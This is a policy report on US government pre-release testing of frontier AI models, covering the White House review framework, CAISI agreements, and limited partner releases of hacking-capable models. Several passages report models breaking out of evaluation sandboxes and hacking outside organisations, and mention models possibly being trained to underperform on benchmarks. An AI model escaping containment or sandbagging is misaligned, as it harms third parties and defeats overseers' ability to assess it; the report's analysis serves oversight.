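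After the two sides narrowed the request, the National Cyber Director's office replied on October 30 that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. It still had to list them, and Bot Mutiny reviewed the list in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One record is a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The date supports the official's claim that the work was finished on time. Another is a draft executive order from May 24, which the government offered as its only record on the framework's legal authority.

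The other 28 records are mostly emails telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a covered model. The first dates from June 25, five weeks before the framework. If the description is accurate, officials were treating at least one model as covered before they had finished the process for deciding which models are covered. The list does not name the model, but OpenAI announced the limited release of GPT-5.6 on June 26.

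The government cited national security as one reason for withholding the framework. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, but Constantin had reported in August that the framework was not classified, although the benchmark and thresholds were. Either that report was wrong or officials later classified at least part of the framework. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the matter by November 6.

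### The NSA's several roles

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objected in October that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. No outside expert checks the result, so a badly designed test or a misread score could go unnoticed.

The NSA also uses frontier models itself. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models" and was talking to developers, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency was already experimenting with versions of Mythos, in part to see how well they found weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Wanting more models for its own work gives the agency a reason to set the threshold low, because developers are invited to share each covered model. They can still refuse, which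 limits the harm a low threshold could do.

The Federation of American Scientists proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors. These are research organisations that work for the government under long-term contracts. Its candidates were:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
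- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal officials would still make the final decision. The proposal takes this division of work from FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors test a product and agencies authorise its use. The federation acknowledged that another assessor would add time and expense but considered both manageable.

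The proposal would help most with technical mistakes. It would do less to limit the influence of the NSA's own interests, because all four centres work for the defence establishment and the NSA sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. A centre that depends on the NSA for contracts may hesitate to contradict it. An assessor sponsored by another department, such as Energy, could disagree more freely.

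#### The case for secrecy

The White House has said little publicly about why it keeps the framework private, but there are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to do badly on them to avoid the label. A model could also pick up the answers from the internet and score above its real skill. If any tasks were built on flaws that the NSA has found but nobody has patched, publishing them would reveal those flaws to attackers. A foreign government could learn even from the threshold which abilities American officials fear most.

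These reasons apply much less to the framework. A company's opponents gain little from learning which office receives a model, how long a decision takes or whether a developer can dispute it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quoted, called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours stronger federal rules, argued in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that rules meant to protect the public do not work if only technology companies know them. Officials could publish the procedure and black out any passage that would reveal the test.

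### What a cyber-only test misses

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then confirmed that its models had broken into outside systems three times. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business daily Yicai, reports that these intrusions happened while the companies were testing AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions on their own. By September Anthropic had revealed another incident, which CBS News called the fourth of its kind.

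A good hacking benchmark would probably have shown that such models could break into a company, but not whether they would do so unprompted, because evaluators running a benchmark tell the model to attack and measure how far it gets. To find that out, evaluators would have to give a model ordinary work, leave it an opportunity to break out, and watch what it did. They would also have to inspect the developer's containment, since a model can reach an outside company only if its test environment has a way out.

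The review also comes late for this danger, because a model that officials first see 30 days before its release to partners may have been in use inside the company for months. Axios found that the August framework did not include a process for companies to report such incidents publicly. The European Union's AI Act, by comparison, requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

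The order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so it also omits biological weapons. The International AI Safety Report, as summarised by the Center for American Progress, lists help with biological, chemical and radiological attacks alongside cyberattacks among the risks from frontier models. The gap is smaller for large general-purpose models, because one that is excellent at biology will often be good enough at programming to qualify anyway, and the order does not limit officials to cyber tests once they have access. The gap is widest for specialist models. For example, a model trained mainly on DNA sequences might be unable to hack anything, and it would then not qualify even if it could help someone design a pathogen. Biden's order had a separate threshold for such models.

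## Briefings and government testing before release

Five American developers had agreed to government testing before Trump signed Executive Order 14409. They made their agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, before the NSA director had any role in deciding which models the order covers. The government may therefore still test a model that is below the order's threshold for hacking skill.

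A developer can also brief officials on a model's capabilities and release plans without letting them use the model. Testing access lets officials or their evaluators run the model themselves and look for what the developer missed. A briefing is quicker and exposes fewer secrets, but officials learn only what the developer has found and chosen to share.

### What the CAISI agreements provide

Anthropic and OpenAI made the first agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The two companies agreed to give the testing centre access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service noted that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every frontier developer.

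Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on May 5, 2026, four weeks before the order, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had by then renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the administration's AI Action Plan. The announcement says that the agreements allow for:

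- evaluation of models before the public can use them, and further assessment afterwards
- joint research on what frontier models can do and how to secure them
- exchange of information between the companies and the government
- testing in classified environments
- help from evaluators in other agencies

The announcement does not say how long a test should last. It describes any product improvements that follow as voluntary, and it mentions no power to delay a launch. Like the order, the agreements leave the decision to release with the developer.

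By May 5, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. That is about two a month if the count began with the first agreements. Testing was routine before the order, though the count does not measure how thorough the tests were.

Other agencies can help fill gaps in CAISI's expertise during classified testing. Their specialists can now join an evaluation and try methods that CAISI's staff may not know.

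### Meta's position

Meta was the most prominent American developer without an agreement. In June 2026 the White House called on the company to submit its models for review (Hale, 2026). The Next Web (2026) described Meta as "conspicuously outside an arrangement its peers have accepted". Meta spokesperson Francis Brennan said the company was working through the details and hoped to sign soon (Quartz, 2026).

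Ben Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, played down the talks. "This is standard practice," he said in a statement carried by the South Korean outlet Herald Business. CAISI had approached other developers in the same way. But a request from the White House is harder to delay than one from a testing office, and this one came about two weeks after the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models.

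Meta had also changed the kind of model it made with Muse Spark, the first model from its Superintelligence Labs unit, released in April 2026. Quartz contrasted it with Meta's older, open Llama models. A closed model suits government testing better because, after launch, the developer can keep correcting problems that officials find.

Meta kept releasing models after the June request. Muse Spark 1.1 came out in July. Meta announced the next generation in *Muse Wonder* (2026) on October 12 and opened it the same day to outside developers and users of its coding product. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed a voluntary accord with Trump and the leaders of other AI companies on September 29. The accord calls for an independent auditor to assess each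 company's internal controls. It does not replace a CAISI agreement, under which government evaluators run the model themselves.

### From briefing to fix

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 on June 26 is the clearest public example of a government briefing that changed a release. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), the company said it had "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities" to the government before the launch. Officials then asked OpenAI to start with a small group of trusted partners, and it did. OpenAI did not mention any testing by officials in the statement, although its agreement with CAISI allowed for it.

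The framework did not exist yet, so the two sides had no written procedure to follow. OpenAI said it was working with the administration on a "repeatable process for future model releases". It also said it did not want this kind of government access process to become the long-term default.

When officials get access to a model, the version they test may differ from the one the public will use. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers need these versions to measure what a model could do if its safeguards failed. A model with hacking skill would still score zero on a hacking test if it were trained to refuse every request for help with an attack. An attacker could still use that skill by finding a jailbreak, or by stealing the weights and retraining the model.

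Testers also need the finished version of the model, because testing a version without safeguards doesn't show how likely the safeguards are to fail. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks without safeguards and 2 of 100 with them. The first result measures how much damage a jailbreak could do. The second suggests that the safeguards work against a user who asks plainly, but testers would have to try disguised requests before they could say much about a determined user.

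After the test, evaluators from different agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The developer can then choose to train the model to refuse another type of request, add a filter, limit who may open an account, postpone the launch or accept the risk. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had a larger model review higher-risk conversations and withhold answers that broke its rules. A company can adjust a safeguard like that without retraining the main model, so it is one of the few substantial changes possible in the last days before a launch.

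### Testing and release by model

The table compares what developers and testers have made public about five launches between April and October 2026.

| Release | Testing and contact with officials | Published findings | What happened to the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The UK AI Security Institute tested its hacking skill | It solved most expert-level challenges and sometimes took over a simulated company network | Anthropic restricted it to selected organisations |
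| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | The Commerce Department intervened on June 12, when the models were already available | Officials were concerned about a weakness in Fable 5 | Anthropic took both models offline |
| GPT-5.6, June 26 | OpenAI briefed officials and used 700,000 GPU-hours to attack its own system; it planned two more weeks of tests by people | It found the beginnings of an exploit in tests with Firefox and Chrome, but produced no working one | OpenAI began with a limited release at the government's request |
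| Muse Spark 1.1, July | Meta and the security company Irregular tested its hacking skill | The model broke into an outside organisation during a test | Meta put it in its Meta AI assistant and offered it to outside developers |
| Muse Wonder, October 12 | Meta ran its own evaluations | Meta announced leading results on agent, memory and coding tasks | Meta opened it to outside developers on the day of the announcement |

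A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one of the chips that run AI models, so OpenAI's 700,000 GPU-hours would keep 1,000 chips busy for about 29 days. OpenAI concluded from its tests that GPT-5.6 had not reached "Cyber Critical", a danger level in the company's risk policy. Officials still asked for a limited release. They may have applied a stricter standard, or they may have wanted defenders to have time to use the model first, which would be reasonable even if OpenAI was right about the danger.

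The table's only test results from a government body come from Britain. American officials have published much less. They told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. On August 3 a White House official announced that the new hacking tests were ready but did not immediately explain which measures they would use or how officials would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

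Kelly (2026) reported on September 25 in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the British institute would not get access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The White House had asked both companies to hold models back. By October 11 it had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

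While the request stood, it prevented a second opinion before release, when one is most useful. The British institute could still test a model after its release, but by then users would already have been exposed to any flaw it found. The episode also showed that a foreign government's access to American models depends on the US government's tolerance as well as the developer's consent.

### What a developer needs to have ready

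For the review to go smoothly, a developer has to prepare well before launch, starting by deciding where the model will run. If testers connect to the developer's own servers, the weights stay there, but the developer may be able to see the testers' questions, some of which may be secret. Installing a copy in a classified government facility keeps the questions secret but takes the weights out of the company's control. The CAISI agreements allow classified testing, and under the August framework officials would keep a covered model in a high-security environment and record who used it.

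A copy with reduced safeguards needs the tightest protection, because anyone who stole it could use the model's full capabilities without having to find a jailbreak.

The developer also has to isolate the test. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked an outside organisation during an evaluation. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) describes how Meta and Irregular had run the model in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from other systems, but the model got out. A team preparing a hacking test should therefore attack the sandbox itself before switching the model on, looking for open connections and working passwords. It also needs someone who can watch the run and stop it.

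If the tests are classified, some of the developer's staff will need security clearances. Otherwise officials could find a serious flaw and have nobody at the company they could lawfully explain it to. Clearances can take months, far longer than the 30 days the order offers for review, so a company must apply before the model is finished.

Testers also need documents showing which tools the model can use, which safeguards are switched on, what the developer has already tried, and how it scored the results. These documents can be long. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* runs to more than 110 pages, with appendices on sample sizes and on the settings and supporting software for each test. Without such details, officials could mistake a difference in method for a change in the model.

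The schedule has to leave time to fix the flaws that testers find. If they report one on day 25 of a 30-day review, the developer has five days to correct it, check that the correction has not broken anything else, and let the testers try again. The developer could allow more time by asking for early findings after ten days, or by setting its launch date only after testing ends. The second option could lose it business, because competitors may release their own models in the meantime.

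### What weeks of testing can miss

The Congressional Research Service named several possible gaps in the order. The review period may be too short to identify risks, developers may decline to take part, and the criteria may be too narrow.

Testing before release is difficult partly because testers make far fewer attempts to get around a model's safeguards than the public can. If each attempt independently has a one in 100,000 chance of success, testers who make 10,000 attempts have about a 10% chance of seeing even one success. A million attempts after release would produce about ten. Even if all 10,000 test attempts fail, testers cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate of about one in 3,300.

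Real testers do better than this because they learn from each failure and concentrate on the approaches that come closest to working. Attackers do the same, and one who finds a trick can immediately share it with thousands of others. The public can also keep trying indefinitely. For example, after 700,000 GPU-hours of automated attacks on GPT-5.6, OpenAI still wanted two more weeks of testing by people, who might find attacks that the automated search had missed.

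More testing time would help, but with diminishing returns. In the example above, doubling the attempts to 20,000 would raise the chance of a success from about 10% to 18%, and testers would need around 300,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of finding the weakness. A longer review is less useful against rare failures than a quick way to respond to them after release. The CAISI agreements provide for assessment after release, and the developer of a closed model can act on what testers report.

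Testers miss other weaknesses because they examine the wrong version. If a company adds a feature or retrains its model after the review, it releases something officials have not seen. Removing safeguards for a test can also make the tested model differ from the released one. After the Muse Spark incident, senators asked Meta in a letter whether the reduced safeguards, the instructions or the context of the evaluation had encouraged the model's behaviour (Senator Blunt Rochester's office, 2026). They also asked how likely such behaviour was in a model with its normal safeguards, which a test of hacking skill does not measure.

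### Models used only inside a company

The order's 30 days are counted back from a planned release to partners. If Alder, the imaginary company, kept its model for its own engineers, it could use the model for years without triggering the order's invitation to give officials access.

Withholding a model from release keeps outsiders from misusing it, which is the danger that release reviews address most directly. But a thief could still steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model itself could break into another company's systems. An internal model may even have more opportunity to do harm than a public one if engineers let it write software, run experiments and use the company's computers with fewer restrictions than a customer would face.

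Stricter release reviews could widen the gap between the models developers use internally and those they release. A developer that expects a long review, or a request to limit its launch, has more reason to keep a model internal and profit from using it, for example to build its next model. Officials would then see the models the company chose to sell and could miss its most capable one.

A developer is free to show officials an internal model. The order lets companies ask about models still under development, and CAISI's evaluations before May 2026 included some unreleased models. But no event prompts a company to show officials such a model. Under Biden's order, planning to train a large model triggered a duty to report, whether or not the company would ever release the model, though officials were entitled only to reports.

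The letter to Meta asked how the model in the hacking incident differed from the models available to the public, and how Meta's safety controls applied to models used internally. Officials would need the same information from every frontier developer to know how large the gap is between internal and public models.

The September accord could apply to these models because the steps that Rugaber and colleagues described do not depend on a launch. Each company is to maintain "robust internal controls", hire an outside auditor to check whether they work, and set up a board committee to consider the auditor's reports. An auditor with full access could examine how a company uses a model it has never announced. However, the reports would go to the company's own directors, and the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". He also suggested that a committee of about ten people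 would "watch over the whole enterprise".

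## Releases limited to selected partners

In a limited release, a developer first gives a risky model to organisations it has chosen, usually ones that defend software or infrastructure. Executive Order 14409 invites developers to choose these trusted partners together with the government, but it sets no rules for choosing them. Anthropic and OpenAI had already begun to write their own rules.

A limited release usually starts with a list of prospective partners, which the developer draws up itself or compiles from applications. The developer checks who each organisation is and how well it protects its accounts, since anyone who steals a partner's password can use the model. Government officials may comment on the list. Partners accept limits on how they use the model, and the developer monitors their requests for signs of misuse. Later the developer can admit more organisations, put the model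 inside a product that returns only certain results, or give the public a version with tighter safeguards. The government's role has ranged from giving general advice to vetting customers individually.

### Project Glasswing

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's April 7 announcement, lists 11 partners besides the company itself: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Nvidia, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave Claude Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The only application process it mentioned was for maintainers of open-source programs.

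Most of these organisations write code that others depend on. A fix by Microsoft or the Linux Foundation can protect millions of users outside the programme. A programme with room for about 50 members protects more people this way than it would by admitting 50 hospitals, which could do little about flaws in software they had bought.

Members could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, to examine finished programs without their source code, and to test their own systems by attacking them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, or about $2 million per member on average. After that, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write). Members were to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within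 90 days.

#### The White House objects to a longer list

Anthropic soon wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of about 120. The White House told the company that it opposed the plan, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Wall Street Journal first reported the opposition on April 29, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026).

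Officials reportedly worried that the model's hacking ability would reach the wrong people and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both more customers and the government. Anthropic denied the second point. "Compute is not a constraint", a spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), adding that the company was talking with the government about giving more parties access.

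In Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, Shakeel Hashim accepted that companies should not decide alone how to deploy such models, but criticised the White House for acting without specific legal authority or any set threshold. Hashim wrote that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but would have risked worsening an already bad relationship with the administration.

The objection lasted about a month. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, the day Trump signed the order, announced about 150 new members, more than twice as many as Anthropic had wanted to add in April. Anthropic said the expansion followed several weeks of work with existing members, the security industry and the US government. The announcement does not explain why officials accepted a larger expansion than the one they had opposed. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security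 requirements before getting access, which would have addressed part of the officials' concern.

The new group filled gaps in the first one, with members from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic said it chose them because a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders cannot check how well they fit this standard.

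Even after the expansion, Glasswing had only about 200 members. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, so the programme's members would make up at most one in a thousand of them.

#### Access without direct use

In August Anthropic extended the successor model, Mythos 5, to more defenders without approving each one for direct use. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how customers of Claude Security, a code-scanning product, could have Mythos 5 scan their code. The customer receives a list of flaws with suggested patches but cannot give the model other instructions. Anthropic was also working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products on the same principle.

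The method limits misuse because a malicious user needs to steer a model towards an attack, and someone who can only press a "scan" button has much less room to do that. A list of flaws is still useful to an attacker, so the product must also make sure that customers scan only code they own.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI relied on applications from the start. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, relaxes a model's safeguards for people and organisations that OpenAI has vetted. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels:

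- GPT-5.5 with its ordinary safeguards, for general work
- GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access, for verified defenders who review code, study malware or check that a patch works
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, for a smaller group doing specialised work such as authorised attacks on a client's systems

OpenAI gave an example of how the three levels of access differ. When a user asked for a working exploit for a flaw that was already public, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to try it on, but would not run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the code for the live attack and tested it on a practice server.

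GPT-5.5-Cyber was little or no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. OpenAI had trained it mainly to refuse fewer requests and did not expect it to score highest on every cyber test. The main benefit of approval for defenders was therefore fewer refusals rather than greater skill, and OpenAI recommended GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for most security teams. Even approved users could not get help with stealing passwords or breaking into other people's systems.

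From June 1, individuals could use the most permissive models only if they turned on stronger protection against phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up a password. Organisations could instead attest that their own login system resisted phishing.

The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Individuals, companies and governments can apply to OpenAI for Blue, but only organisations can apply for Red. OpenAI checks individuals' identity and their use of hardware security keys, which are physical devices needed to log in, according to its troubleshooting guide. Members may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not resell access. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

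A member who stays in the same tier can have less freedom with the newest models than with earlier ones. Blue members get relaxed safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol but ordinary safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 models, where only Red members get the relaxed ones. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval on top of Red. OpenAI is retiring GPT-5.5-Cyber and will remove it from its developer service on February 1, 2027.

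### The preview of GPT-5.6

The developers behind Glasswing and Trusted Access decided to restrict their models before officials asked. But OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the request of two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one for science and technology policy. They wanted only a small set of partners to have the model at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

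By then, OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. On June 24 its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. One of Axios' sources said officials had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI knew it might have to release the model in stages, but had not expected officials to approve each customer or limit the first group to about 20.

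#### Who approved the list

OpenAI's public and internal accounts of the partner selection differ. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI's launch post of June 26, describes the partners as organisations "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that officials received a list. But according to The Information, Altman told staff in a June 25 memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

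WIRED reported that OpenAI sent the government a list of names and got feedback on it (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, posted on the University of Georgia's website). Executives said they could not share details of how the White House judged the names.

In emails that the National Cyber Director's office withheld from Protect Democracy, AI companies were told which partners could have early access. This also suggests that partners needed officials' approval. So OpenAI proposed the partners, and officials decided which of them could start.

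OpenAI did not disclose which organisations had access to the model, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. They could use it through OpenAI's service for developers and its coding product, Codex, but not through ChatGPT. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that they could also use it through Amazon's Bedrock platform.

OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether partners could do normal work without the safeguards getting in their way. The company warned that the safeguards would block some legitimate requests, and said that reports from partners would help it reduce these errors before the wider launch. Unlike Anthropic with Glasswing, OpenAI did not present the preview as a project for defenders.

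#### Thirteen days

OpenAI said this process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, companies, defenders and partners abroad. The company called the preview a short-term step and the strongest path to a broad release within weeks.

CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Late on July 7, OpenAI announced a public launch for Thursday, July 9. The partner stage had lasted 13 days. Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light", but a White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

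Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, confirmed that all three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, would come out together on Thursday. Customers no longer needed anyone's approval. Eligible paying users of ChatGPT could choose among the versions, and developers paid $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for Sol, according to Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026). OpenAI had announced the same prices for the preview, so the first partners got early access but no discount. Three weeks after the launch, OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% and of Terra by 20%, according to a copy of its launch post on Tabbit.

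### One model in two versions

Releasing a model to selected partners first delays access for everyone else, including the many users who have no interest in hacking. To address this, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9, 2026, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing members. In Fable 5, safeguards intercepted questions on certain subjects, such as risky work in cybersecurity, and passed them to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards in Mythos 5.

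Anthropic tuned the safeguards to err on the side of blocking, so they caught some harmless requests. On average, they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Security professionals would have triggered them far more often than office workers, because people defending a system often ask the same questions as people attacking it.

Anthropic repeated this form of release on September 1 with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and again in November with version 5.2. Test results in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* show that the two versions perform similarly outside the restricted subjects. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Mythos now costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

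The design's weakness is that the public version, Fable, contains all the skill of the restricted version, Mythos. Anyone who jailbreaks Fable gets some of what Anthropic grants to approved Mythos users, without any check on who they are. Three days after Fable 5 launched, officials became concerned about a weakness in it and acted against both versions at the same time.

#### How to get Mythos now

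Security teams apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, and life scientists apply through a separate programme. Anthropic reorganised the cyber programme on October 6. All three of its tiers include Mythos, but they differ in which safeguards Anthropic relaxes.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
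| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, and writing exploits | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None |

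Applicants for the upper tiers must attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic requires members, except some customers with an existing exemption, to let it retain data to look for misuse. In every tier, it bans extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data, among other acts. A security firm that wants to use the model on a client's behalf needs a second approval.

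The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. Anthropic has not described a similar government role in the other two tiers. Existing Glasswing members, the first organisations to get Mythos, move to the Specialized tier.

### Whether officials can favour some firms

Early access to a model is worth money. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations privately lobbied Anthropic for Mythos Preview in the two months after April 7. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell protection against hackers, had the model, and competitors without it had to match them using weaker tools. Whoever chooses the partners can therefore help one company at another's expense.

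Critics fear that officials will use this power to reward friends. Roytburg and Nolan reported the concern that, without published criteria or an appeal process, the government can decide who reaches the market and a rejected company has no legal recourse. They also cited Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who argued that since Mythos the country had had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Combs, in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, quoted John Coleman of the free-speech group FIRE, who warned of a future in which a few people control a powerful technology "without democratic transparency and accountability".

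None of these reports names a company that officials rejected for a bad reason. This is only weak evidence that it didn't happen, because neither the names on the GPT-5.6 list nor the reasons for choosing them are public. A company that officials removed from the list might not know that OpenAI had proposed it.

The White House official replied that decisions on scope belong to the companies, but that does not fit Altman's memo or the emails about which partners could have access. OpenAI answered that the arrangement was temporary. That was true for GPT-5.6, and the partners' 13-day lead is unlikely to determine whether many businesses succeed or fail. But the order sets no limit on how long a later partner stage could last, and Anthropic's Specialized tier has no end date.

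A better defence of official involvement is that someone has to choose the partners. If officials stayed out, Anthropic and OpenAI would hold the same power, and they have commercial reasons to prefer large customers. Intelligence agencies may also know that an applicant is a front for a foreign government, which a developer could easily miss. This justifies letting officials object to an applicant for security reasons, but not keeping the grounds for selection secret from every applicant.

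### Foreign and small organisations

Glasswing's second group came from more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a list of 14 that the Financial Times obtained from a person familiar with the matter:

- in Europe: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland
- in Asia and the Pacific: Australia, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea
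- in North America: Canada

NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to the newspaper report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). All 14 countries are friendly to the United States, and none is in Africa or Latin America.

Foreign organisations waited longer when officials had more control. OpenAI planned to add some international partners to the GPT-5.6 preview in its second week, while Mythos 5 returned in June, first to a set of American organisations. When asked whether such restrictions contradicted its effort to build a US-led AI coalition, the State Department told Combs that American technology dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". That may be true of the policy as a whole, but it does not address when an ally's power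 company can check its systems.

Foreign users benefit when an American company patches a program they also run. If the flaw is in software that only their own country uses, such as a national tax system, they benefit only if its maintainers also have access to the model. Anthropic said in June that it wanted to extend its geographical reach much further.

Small organisations have gained more. In April, nearly all the named Glasswing partners were very large organisations. Since October, an independent researcher with an ordinary paid Claude account has been able to apply for Mythos 5.2 and expect an answer in about two days. OpenAI is stricter with individuals, who cannot apply for Daybreak Red and so cannot use it to get relaxed safeguards on GPT-6.2 models.

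A small firm that tests other companies' defences is a harder case. It can apply for Anthropic's Red Team tier even if it has none of the standard proofs, such as an industry accreditation or credit for a recently discovered flaw. In that case, it needs a business registration at least a year old, at least two testers with recognised certificates, public information about its services, and a reference or report from recent work. A new company with one brilliant tester would not qualify. Meanwhile, larger competitors could use Mythos to win the clients the new company needs to build a record.

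### Published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists proposed in October that NIST, in consultation with the directors of the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on their function. Such criteria would give more weight to what an organisation does than to its size or its contacts in Washington. A water utility could then check whether it qualified before spending money on an application, and a rejected company could point to the criterion it had met.

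Officials could keep intelligence about particular applicants secret and publish everything else. They might object that a public standard would teach spies how to pass, but Anthropic's programme suggests that this risk is manageable. It tells applicants which certificates, reports and security measures it wants, then checks the evidence against independent sources. A spy who reads the rules still has to produce a real accreditation and a year-old business that passes the check.

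Criteria alone would not stop favouritism, because many more organisations will qualify than a first group of 20 can hold, and officials would still have to choose among them. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, but the order has no equivalent provision. A pattern of favouritism would be much easier to detect if the government gave each rejected organisation a reason and a second reviewer, and published the number of requests it refused. It could do this without naming the partners, which might make them targets for people trying to steal their access.

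## What a head start of weeks gives defenders

Officials and developers justify early access mainly by arguing that it lets defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have similarly capable models. Since April 2026, selected partners have found a very large number of flaws. Repairs have been much slower, and most of the delay comes after the model finishes searching.

### Five steps from flaw to repair

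A flaw stops being useful to attackers only when defenders have completed five steps:

1. Finding: a person or a model notices code that looks wrong.
2. Confirming: someone reproduces the problem and judges how serious it is.
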